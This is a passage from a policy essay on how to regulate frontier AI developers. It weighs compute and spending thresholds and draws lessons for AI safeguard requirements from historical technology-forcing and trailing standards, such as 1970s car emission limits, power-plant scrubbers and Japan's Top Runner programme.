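Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubted that compute is good enough even for a first filter. Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Lawmakers had little basis for choosing, because researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. A line set too high would be "decorative". Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more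 of their training data, but these problems appear far below either threshold.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker than they look because they compare parameters rather than training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses as much compute if it trains on twenty times as much text.

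Hooker recommends replacing a fixed number with a line that adjusts every year to cover a certain percentage of new models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep up with the field, but the number of models covered would depend on how many small ones are released. If the law covered the top 5%, and releases rose from 200 to 2,000 because hobbyists published 1,800 more small models, it would cover 100 models instead of 10.

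Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay overlooked what the thresholds were for. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk, but said that better measures, such as test results, come too late for a first filter. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones. But it argued that the frontier models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

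That was a fair description of the field until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below 10^26. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concluded that nearly every major regulation relied on the outdated assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all, and had thought it unlikely that improvements after pre-training would let models skip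 whole generations.

Kaplan's disclosure is stronger evidence for Hooker, since it concerns models at the frontier. A filter does little damage by sending harmless models to testing, but a dangerous model that it misses may never get a test. Still, the disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer algorithms are three times as efficient. Matching Fable would then still take 10^26 operations. These are guesses, but they suggest that compute could remain a useful filter if lawmakers keep lowering the line.

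### Covering developers by what they spend

Lawmakers could also base the trigger on the developer instead of the model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

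Supporters of regulating companies rather than models give o1-mini as an example of what model-based triggers miss, and argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do. Some risks also don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's security systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build powerful models of its own. If the rules covered companies, lawmakers wouldn't need to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found.

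Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that US law often regulates drugs one at a time but banks as whole companies. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks. They also reject a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

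The 2026 evidence supports much of this. At its present level of spending, Anthropic would pass $1 billion a year even if only a fifth of one quarter's compute bill went on development. Its smaller models would be covered however little compute they took. But a spending threshold can become outdated. In 2023, when Anthropic was already a leading developer, a $1 billion threshold that counted only compute would have missed it, because its compute bill for the whole year was less than half that.

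A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They also discuss a hybrid, in which a company that trains even one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties for all its activities. Unlike many of SB 53's duties, these would extend to its smaller models. A developer that never trained such a model would still escape these duties, unless the law also covered companies that met a spending test.

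Dangerous models from small companies are a harder problem. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, a developer could pay for several runs a year and stay below $1 billion. As algorithms improve, it could match today's leaders for less and less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules even then, because they would have the most advanced models. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer".

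## What happened when laws demanded technology that did not yet exist?

After lawmakers decide which companies a rule covers, they have to decide how much to require of them. American carmakers in the 1970s are the best-documented case of companies facing a requirement that none could meet. Two smaller cases, a limit on a gas in plastics factories and California's quota for electric cars, ended very differently from each other.

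### What Congress asked of the carmakers

At first, American regulators asked only for technology that already existed. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to make emission controls compulsory on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers replied that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected a device and put it on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). In 1965 Congress similarly allowed federal limits on car exhaust only if existing technology could meet them.

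Progress on car emission controls was slow, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The cabinet secretary in charge told the Senate in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

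At the end of 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975 cars emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, an ingredient of smog) than the limits for 1970 cars allowed. The amendments also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides, another ingredient of smog, from their 1971 level by the 1976 model year.

The hydrocarbon limit would drop from 4.1 to 0.41 grams per mile, and the carbon monoxide limit from 34 to 3.4. By 1974 regulators had lowered the limits only to 3.0 and 28, so 1975 cars would have to be seven or eight times cleaner. Each car also had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, and manufacturers could be fined up to $10,000 for each one that didn't.

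Congress let the companies choose the technology and gave them what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and shown that the technology wasn't available, if a delay was essential to the public interest, and if a National Academy of Sciences study hadn't found that the technology was available.

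### A device that worked on forklifts

No carmaker could meet the limits in 1970, but chemists already had a rough idea of how to do it. The engineer Eugene Houdry had invented the catalytic converter, in which exhaust passes over a metal such as platinum. The metal makes leftover fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* describes how Engelhard, a company that worked with precious metals, improved the device for forklift trucks. Its researchers coated a ceramic honeycomb with platinum, which gave the gas a large surface to react on. The forklift market was too small to pay for the research, but the team's leader had cars in mind all along.

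Converters were harder to use on cars because the lead in ordinary gasoline ruined the catalyst, and nobody had tested them in freezing cold or great heat. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* says that carmakers became serious about adapting the converter only after the 1970 Act.

This situation closely fits the National Research Council's definition of a technology-forcing standard, which is a limit that companies can meet with technology that is not yet ready for wide commercial use but that an experiment or pilot has shown to be feasible. By this definition, a legislature that demanded something with no working prototype would be taking a greater risk than Congress did in 1970.

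Carmakers also needed the government to change the fuel supply, because leaded gasoline would have ruined their catalytic converters. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make nearly lead-free gasoline generally available by July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

### The carmakers' warnings and Honda's engine

Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the 90% emissions cuts "could prevent continued production of automobiles", one of several such warnings in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). In 1972 General Motors said that production might stop completely, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. In 1973 Chrysler said in a full-page New York Times advertisement that the rules could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car.

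*Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) found that car companies mostly attacked the standards as unreasonably expensive rather than impossible. The companies expected worse fuel economy, poorer handling and fewer models to choose from.

Honda, then better known for motorcycles than for cars, met the 1975 limits without a converter. Its CVCC engine had a small extra chamber beside the spark plug. The plug lit a fuel-rich mixture there, and the flame spread into a main cylinder that held far more air than usual, so the fuel burned more completely. In late 1972, while the American companies' appeal was before the court, the EPA tested small cars with the engine and they passed. Honda then fitted the design to a full-sized Chevrolet, which needed more cleaning up than a light car, and it passed as well.

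Honda had shown that the 1975 limits could be met, but most of the industry still chose converters. Chen and colleagues explain that carmakers thought the alternatives were riskier because they all raised nitrogen oxide emissions, and a much stricter limit on those emissions was due a year later. Converters also let companies keep the engines they already made.

### The court case over a forecast

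In the spring of 1972, Volvo, Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and International Harvester, which made light trucks, applied for the one-year suspension. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars. One met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles with a complete control system. In May, William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, nevertheless refused the delay, because the law required the companies to show that the technology wasn't available and he thought they could probably comply by 1975.

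To reach that conclusion, EPA staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled, and multiplied them by a factor for wear to predict emissions at 50,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars they used 0.80, which implied that the cars would emit less as they aged. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which is legal, while the Academy's gives 0.75, nearly twice the limit.

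General Motors had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst and had no cars with the system the EPA preferred. EPA staff therefore took GM cars without converters and assumed that converters would work as well on them as they had on other companies' cars, mostly Fords. The forecast for the whole industry was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected General Motors' argument that "available" meant already in existence when a company applied. They reasoned that engineers could keep improving their designs for two more years, so a regulator could rely on a forecast. But when the only real tests conflicted with its forecast, the regulator had to explain why its method was reliable, which the EPA had not done.

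The judges also disagreed with the agency about which mistake would be worse. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that a wrong refusal could be corrected later by relaxing the limits, but a wrong suspension could not be corrected. The judges replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, the government would be unlikely to close it down, since about one American job in seven depended on cars. The government would relax the limits to what General Motors could manage, and Ford would have spent money on cars that cost more and drove worse than they needed to. A year's delay would do little damage to the air because the 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars.

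The same thing could happen under an AI law. In the earlier example, Developer B blocks 70% of attempts at misuse and A blocks 60%. If a legislature demanded 90%, B might meet that standard with a safeguard that also turned away many innocent customers, while A fell short. If the legislature then lowered the standard to 60% to keep A in business, B would be left with the less attractive product.

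Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with the court's close review of the engineering, and admitted not knowing enough about the EPA's extrapolations to judge them. Bazelon would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its methods before deciding. Good information was scarce partly because the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls (Vinsel, *Establishing the State of the Art*). The EPA's hearings were one of the few ways to learn how far each company had progressed.

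### What slipped and what arrived

In April 1973 the EPA granted the year's delay and set interim limits that were still half the 1974 figures. More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable and loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides. Chen and colleagues' figures, in grams per mile, compare the limits in force with what Congress had first asked for.

| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
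|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| **Original demand for 1975 (nitrogen oxides: 1976)** | **0.41** | **3.4** | **0.4** |
| 1975 and 1976 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977 to 1979 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. Even then, the EPA let about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The original nitrogen oxide limit did not take effect until 1994, eighteen years after the date Congress had chosen.

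The interim limits had brought catalytic converters into most new cars by 1977, though someone judging the 1970 Act that year might well have called it a failure. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, reviewing the whole Act, reported unmet standards, postponed deadlines and long court disputes. No new car sold in the United States had a converter in 1974. The National Research Council's figures show that more than 80% had one in 1975, and nearly all by 1980.

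The first catalytic converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides. The three-way catalyst removes them along with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but only if the engine keeps the mix of air and fuel within a very narrow range. That takes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to adjust the fuel. In 1981, 69% of new cars had such a system or fuel injection, up from under 5% a year before. Compared with an uncontrolled car, that year's limits cut hydrocarbons by 95%, carbon monoxide by 96% and nitrogen oxides by 71%.

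The equipment was expensive, but it cost far less than Chrysler had advertised. Chen and colleagues collected estimates of between $875 and $1,350 per car in 1981, in 2002 dollars. Chrysler's figure of $1,300 is more than $5,000 in 2002 dollars. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chrysler's included five years of fuel and upkeep and assumed the original limit on nitrogen oxides. But spending on fuel and upkeep turned out to be lower with the converter. Carmakers could tune engines for economy again and clean up the emissions in the exhaust system, and studies of the 1975 cars found that buyers saved between $65 and $310 overall.

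Regulators' forecasts were wrong too, but by less than manufacturers'. When the EPA compared forecasts with actual costs, it found that its own estimates had been within about 20%, while manufacturers' had ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. The EPA was assessing its own forecasts, so the comparison may be biased in its favor.

### How much the law caused

Carmakers might have cleaned up their cars even without the laws, as buyers grew more worried about smog. One way to check is to look at when companies filed patents. Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls that companies filed between 1970 and 1998. Filings rose quickly in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when they began to rise again.

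Lee and colleagues then tested whether patents followed strictness, measured by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car. They controlled for the general level of patenting in the car industry and looked at seven periods separately. The link was clear for 1970 to 1973 and for 1990 to 1993, around the two most demanding laws. It was weakly negative from 1978 to 1981, after Congress had postponed the deadlines. Suppliers responded as well as carmakers, and catalyst makers developed the core of the three-way system.

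The study measures a law's strictness by the cost of equipment, which depends partly on what companies invent, so an expensive invention makes the law look stricter. There were also only two demanding laws in thirty years. The study is therefore better evidence that invention followed the legislative timetable than that a given level of strictness produces a given amount of invention.

Europe offers a rough comparison. The National Research Council notes that European regulators required new emission controls only after these had succeeded on the American market. Volkswagen fitted catalytic converters to cars for the United States in the 1970s, but the European Community did not require them on new cars until the early 1990s. Companies had the technology in both places but used it widely much earlier in the United States, where the law was stricter.

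A strict law wasn't enough by itself, however. In 1969 the US Department of Transportation began trying to make carmakers install airbags, and by 1970 it had set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats. Airbags did not become compulsory until almost twenty years later. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the airbag mandate with the EPA's catalytic converter mandate, which applied to the same companies at almost the same time. It concludes that the EPA succeeded in forcing converters onto cars, and that the difference came from politics and how regulators applied the rules, not from the difficulty or cost of the technology.

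Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, doubt that technical difficulty can be ruled out so easily as a reason the demand for airbags failed. Carmakers had introduced airbags by 1973, but that doesn't show that they and their suppliers had solved the engineering. They think Gerard and Lave treated both airbags and catalytic converters as black boxes. Both groups agree that the legal demand set off the work on converters, but they disagree about why a similar demand failed for airbags, which matters to anyone hoping to copy the success.

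### Vinyl chloride

Factories turn vinyl chloride gas into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that several cases in one factory could hardly be chance. The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 50 parts per million by emergency order in April, and to 1 part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift, in October.

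The plastics industry said it couldn't meet OSHA's vinyl chloride limit of 1 part per million. A study it commissioned estimated that about two million jobs would be lost if the plastics plants closed. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975 and ruled that OSHA could require improvements that companies had not yet developed. OSHA also let workers wear respirators where equipment alone didn't reach the limit, so a plant could stay open while its engineers worked to meet it.

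Most plants complied within about two years. They sealed leaks and automated jobs that had brought workers close to the gas. Goodrich also developed a way to strip leftover gas out of the finished plastic and reuse it, saving money on material that used to escape.

Accounts of the case usually compare a forecast of about $1 billion with actual spending of roughly a quarter of that. Neither figure is precise. Some of the spending also went towards meeting a separate EPA limit on the plants' outdoor emissions, and companies would have modernised some of the equipment anyway. Still, the industry had predicted closure, and it was able to pay for compliance.

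### California's quota for electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required the seven largest carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2% of each company's new cars in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the companies were selling almost none. General Motors had shown a fast electric prototype, the Impact, that January, which made such cars look closer to market than they were.

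In 1996, after an expert panel reported that better batteries would not arrive in time, the California Air Resources Board dropped its zero-emission car quotas for 1998 to 2002. It kept the 10% quota for 2003 but later let carmakers fill much of it with very clean gasoline cars and hybrids. Carmakers sued, and a federal judge halted the rule in 2002. The next year the board rewrote it again and allowed companies to build a small number of fuel-cell cars instead.

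Carmakers put a few thousand battery cars on the road in those years. General Motors built about 1,100 of its EV1, the production version of the Impact, and estimated the cost at around $1 billion. It took the cars back when the leases ended and scrapped most of them.

People disagree about what the mandate achieved after that. The consultancy MJBA (2018) describes California as a proving ground for vehicle technology that other places later adopted, and Lee and colleagues count zero-emission cars as another radical change that regulation set off. The strongest evidence for this view is Tesla's revenue from the mandate's credits. The quota never disappeared, and companies that fell short could buy credits from those that exceeded it. Tesla's first quarterly profit, announced in 2013, was $11 million, and $68 million of its revenue that quarter came from selling these credits.

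Sceptics argue that laptop and phone makers paid for most of the early progress in lithium-ion batteries, and that California hadn't planned this. Government subsidies, above all in China, paid for much of the later progress. The mandate probably helped one important company survive and kept others doing some research, but this fell far short of what the board demanded in 1990 and came more than a decade late.

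### What the successful demands had in common

In each case an inspector could tell whether a company had complied. A laboratory could measure grams per mile or parts per million, and California only had to count cars. The harm was also familiar. By 1970 cars were producing over 60% of American air pollution by common estimates, and the workers in Louisville had died of a disease with a known cause. So legislators didn't have to defend the goal while companies disputed the means.

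The cases differed most in how close the technology was. Converters already worked on forklifts, and sealing pipes and recovering gas was ordinary chemical engineering. California had a prototype car, but it needed a battery nobody had made to succeed. California's quota also counted sales, so a company needed willing buyers as well as good engineers. The 1975 exhaust limits applied to every new model on sale, so buyers could not choose an exempt car.

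This suggests that forcing rules mostly speed up technology that is already on its way. *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law-review article, makes a similar criticism of American pollution law in general. Companies met nearly all of the first round of standards by adding existing equipment where the pollution came out, and had little reason to redesign their processes. The catalytic converter, though very effective, is also this kind of addition.

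Requiring AI developers to block 90% of attempts to misuse their models for computer break-ins would have some of these advantages. The harm is no longer hypothetical after the attack on Hugging Face, and in the earlier example one developer already blocks 70%. But measurement would be much harder than it was for car exhaust, because attackers look for ways around a safeguard. One that blocked 90% of attempts in a March test might block far fewer by June.

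## What happened when standards followed what industry already did?

Lawmakers usually ask for less than Congress asked of carmakers in 1970. They base their requirements on what firms can already do. The results depend on which firms they look at and whether anyone raises the requirements as practice improves.

### Proven technology

The 1970 Clean Air Act treated new factories and power plants differently from cars. It required the EPA to set limits that a new plant could meet with the best system of emission reduction that the agency found "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In 1971 the EPA limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds for each ton of raw material. The agency based this limit mainly on what a kiln with fabric filters, which work like vacuum-cleaner bags, had already achieved. It estimated that pollution controls would make up about 12% of the cost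 of building a plant.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers argued that the EPA could not call a system adequately demonstrated unless existing cement plants could meet the limit. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. As in the carmakers' case earlier that year, the agency could rely on a reasonable forecast, because the limit applied to plants that companies had yet to build. The technology did not have to be in routine use, but the agency could not rely on a "crystal ball". It could assume less when companies had less time to prepare, and these limits took effect at once.

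Suppose Developer B from the earlier example, whose safeguard blocks 70% of misuse attempts, also had an improved version that blocked 80% in careful trials. A regulator bound by the phrase "adequately demonstrated" could probably demand 80%, but not 90%.

Even a standard based on existing equipment needs good measurements. The EPA relied partly on two days of tests at a Pennsylvania plant, which put emissions at about 0.20 pounds per ton, well under the limit. It did not give the companies the details until four months after it adopted the rule. An engineer whom one of the companies consulted then calculated that the true figure was about 0.40, which would have exceeded the limit. The EPA did not reply to this criticism, so the judges sent the rule back to the agency. They upheld the limits two years later, after the EPA had answered, according to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975),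 a summary of the second ruling.

### What the scrubber rules led firms to invent

The EPA used the same power to limit sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. Plants could comply by installing scrubbers, which usually spray the exhaust gas with a limestone mixture that absorbs the sulfur dioxide. A London power station had used a scrubber as early as 1926, but American power companies had only three commercial units running in 1971. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite.

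The 1971 limit let companies choose how to comply. A plant that burned low-sulfur coal might need no pollution-control equipment, while one that burned high-sulfur coal might have to remove 85% of its sulfur dioxide. In 1979 the EPA required nearly all new coal plants to remove between 70% and 90%, depending on the coal, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted American patents for controlling sulfur dioxide. Inventors filed no more than four a year before 1970, although the government had funded research since 1955. Once there were national standards, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Changes in public research spending explained about 4% of the variation in patents over time, while the timing of laws and expected laws explained 39%. The 39% may be too high, because the researchers used their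 own judgment to decide when each law's influence on inventors began and ended.

The strictness of the rule also affected what people invented. In the early 1970s, patents grew quickly for methods of cleaning coal before burning it, which remove less than 30% of the sulfur. These patents collapsed after 1979, when the methods could no longer satisfy the rule for new plants. Engineers worked instead on dry scrubbers, which are simpler and remove 80% to 90%. The cost of building a standard wet scrubber halved over about twenty years.

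A standard that proven technology can meet may still cause a lot of invention, because it creates customers for the technology. But companies have little reason to do better than the rule requires. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) examined 180 scrubbers at American coal plants. Of the 41 that came under the 1979 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Most of the others qualified for the rule's lower requirement of 70%. Inventions from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. Four years after it was granted, an average patent saved a plant about $4,000 a year, out of running costs of about $3 million.

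In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% requirement with permits that power companies could buy and sell. A plant that removed more sulfur dioxide now had spare permits to sell. Of the 26 scrubbers that Popp counted from this period, 73% removed at least 95% of the sulfur dioxide, and the newly patented technology improved removal as well as lowering costs.

Taylor and colleagues doubt that permit trading improved scrubbers, because the best ones could already remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989. Both accounts may be right, since a power company that had to remove only 90% had no reason to pay for 95%. Popp's evidence for the later period is also weaker because power companies no longer had to buy scrubbers. Many switched to low-sulfur coal instead, and those that still chose scrubbers may have been the ones that wanted to remove the most.

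If a law required AI developers to block 70% of misuse, they would have the same incentive as the power companies. They would look for ways to block 70% that cost less or annoyed fewer customers, and would gain nothing under the law by reaching 80%.

### The best current performers

For the most toxic air pollutants, Congress first tried to base limits on risk. Starting in 1970, the EPA had to find the level at which each pollutant harmed people and set a limit with an ample margin of safety. Scientists often couldn't determine that level. In twenty years the agency set limits for seven pollutants, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016).

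In 1990 Congress listed nearly 200 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base limits for large sources on the cleanest plants in each industry. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% achieve, or the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must match the best similar plant. The EPA cannot use cost as a reason to relax these minimums, called floors, but it must consider cost before setting stricter limits.

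Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the cleanest six emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 units of a pollutant. Their average is 3, so the limit would be 3 before any allowance for day-to-day variation. Forty-six plants would have to cut their emissions, including two of the cleanest six, but none would have to invent anything, since four plants already comply.

The early results were mixed. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) studied five of the most expensive rules that the EPA issued between 1995 and 2000. Printing plants and paper mills made important cuts in emissions before their deadlines, although the paper mills cut less than the EPA had forecast. Oil refineries, drug factories and furniture makers made little or no extra reduction. The plants reported their own emissions, usually from engineering calculations, and the data were good enough to study only five of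 13 manufacturing industries.

Some companies may have acted before the federal rules arrived. Fraas and Egorenkov cite research showing that paper mills cut chloroform releases by 99%, with much of the reduction coming before the rule took effect. If slower companies have already caught up with the leaders, a standard based on what the leaders do will require little further change.

The rule for power plants looks more successful. In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired plants under the same part of the Act, as EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) explains. The campaign group EDF reports that mercury from power plants fell by 86% between 2010 and 2017. Coal plants generated about a third less electricity over those years, according to EPA's *Progress Report*, but even allowing for that, mercury emissions per unit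 of coal power must have fallen by nearly 80%. Part of that is probably because old, dirty plants closed, and not all of them closed because of the rule.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan used the best products on sale to set targets for energy efficiency. Its earlier targets had largely reflected what manufacturers told officials they could do. In 1998, after the Kyoto climate agreement, the government revised its energy law and started the Top Runner programme. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *Top Runner Program* (2015), a government brochure, explains that officials set each category's target by finding the most efficient product on the market and considering how far technology is likely to improve. The average efficiency of each manufacturer's products, weighted by sales, must reach that target by a set year. The deadline is three to ten years away, according to slides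 from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

Suppose the best refrigerator on sale uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year, and officials make that the target. A company could comply if 60% of its sales were a new model that used 270 and 40% were a model that used 345, because the average would be 300. Japan doesn't ban products that miss the target, according to the International Energy Agency's page *Top Runner Programme*. A manufacturer can therefore keep selling a less efficient product that some customers want, if it sells enough efficient ones.

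The targets sometimes go slightly beyond existing products. For small air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3% to 4% better than the best models of 2005, according to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017). Officials set it after manufacturers and others judged in discussions that this much improvement was feasible.

Manufacturers often beat the forecasts by a wide margin. The table combines figures from the agency's brochure, *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006) from Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ), and the *Briefing sheet* from the economy ministry (METI).

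| Product | Period (fiscal years) | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997 to 2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997 to 2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997 to 2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998 to 2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005 to 2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Gasoline cars | 1995 to 2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

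The percentages measure different things. The 43.0% for refrigerators between 2005 and 2010 is the fall in electricity use, while the 48.8% for cars is the rise in distance per litre, which means about a third less fuel for the same distance.

The agency credits the manufacturers' efforts and says that every category beat expectations, but three categories in its own table fell short, one of them with a gain of 13.1% against an expected 30.3%. The large successes are also hard to interpret. Refrigerators improved by nearly twice the forecast, but the programme may have pushed manufacturers to do more, or officials may have set an easy target for an industry that was improving anyway. The figures include no comparison with similar products that had no target, so they can't show which explanation is right.

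### A standard left alone

American fuel economy standards stayed the same for years while industry practice improved. In 1975 Congress required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the average before the law. The government relaxed the standard for a few years, restored it in 1990 and kept it there until 2010. For several years from the mid-1990s, Congress barred the Department of Transportation from spending money on raising it.

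Engineers kept improving cars throughout this period, but carmakers used most of the improvement to add weight and power. Between 1980 and 2006, the average fuel economy of new vehicles rose by just over 15%, while their weight rose by 26% and their horsepower by 107%, according to MIT News' *Cars on steroids*. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimates that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels.

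For a vehicle that got 20 miles per gallon in 1980, a 15% improvement would bring it to 23, and a 60% improvement to 32. Over 10,000 miles, it would use about 435 gallons at 23 miles per gallon and about 313 at 32. The difference of 122 gallons is a rough measure of the fuel savings lost per vehicle because the law required so little. The exact size is uncertain, as an earlier version of Knittel's study put the possible gain at nearly 50%, according to *Automobiles on Steroids*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

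The frozen standard wasn't the only cause. Many buyers wanted larger and faster vehicles, and fuel was cheap for much of the period. Knittel notes that when gasoline prices rose by more than 70% between 2004 and 2008, the fuel economy of new cars improved by about 10%. Buyers had also moved to light trucks, which faced a weaker standard and grew from about a fifth of sales in 1980 to just over half in 2004. Buyers valued the extra power, but the law was meant to save fuel, and for two decades it didn't require carmakers to use any of their progress for that.

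Knittel also found that carmakers could meet the tougher standards adopted in 2007 by doing little more than halting the growth in weight and power. Congress could therefore have raised the standard substantially without requiring any new invention.

An AI law with a fixed requirement could have the same result. Suppose better methods let Developer B either block 85% of misuse attempts, or keep blocking 70% while turning away far fewer innocent customers. If the law requires only 50%, it gives B no reason to choose the safer option, and B would probably choose to turn away fewer customers because they would notice the difference.

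### The case for trailing standards

With a trailing standard, the regulator doesn't have to work out how much safety is enough. The EPA made little progress on toxic pollutants while it had to find a safe level for each one. Once it could start from what the cleanest plants did, it made more headway, and by 1992 it had identified 174 types of source to regulate. Similarly, nobody knows what share of misuse a safeguard must block before a powerful AI model is safe to release. Regulators could more easily find out which developer has the best safeguard and ask the others to match it.

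Mistakes also tend to do less harm when the technology already exists. The EPA overestimated the capital cost of one set of rules for paper mills by between 30% and 100%, according to a study that Fraas and Egorenkov quote, but nobody had to shut an industry down or rewrite the law as a result. A technology-forcing standard can fail altogether, as the American airbag requirement of the early 1970s did.

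Enforcement is easier too. A company can't easily claim that a standard is impossible if a competitor already meets it, whereas the government had to argue about forecasts when carmakers said the 1975 limits were impossible. The regulator also has less reason to fear that a penalty would close the whole industry, since the leaders already comply.

Trailing standards can do a lot of good if the gap between firms is wide. Suppose Developers A, B and C block 60%, 70% and 40% of attempts, and each faces 100. Raising A and C to B's level would stop 40 more attempts, while raising B to 90% would stop only 20 more. The benefit could be larger if attackers look for the weakest model, but they could then turn to Developer D if the law still didn't cover it.

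Companies that lag behind can catch up only if they learn how the leaders do it. Power companies could buy scrubbers from suppliers, and the number of American suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. From 1973 the EPA paid for a regular conference where engineers from power companies, suppliers and government exchanged experience. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought the conference was essential to the technology's development. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best safeguards secret, and publishing the details could help attackers.

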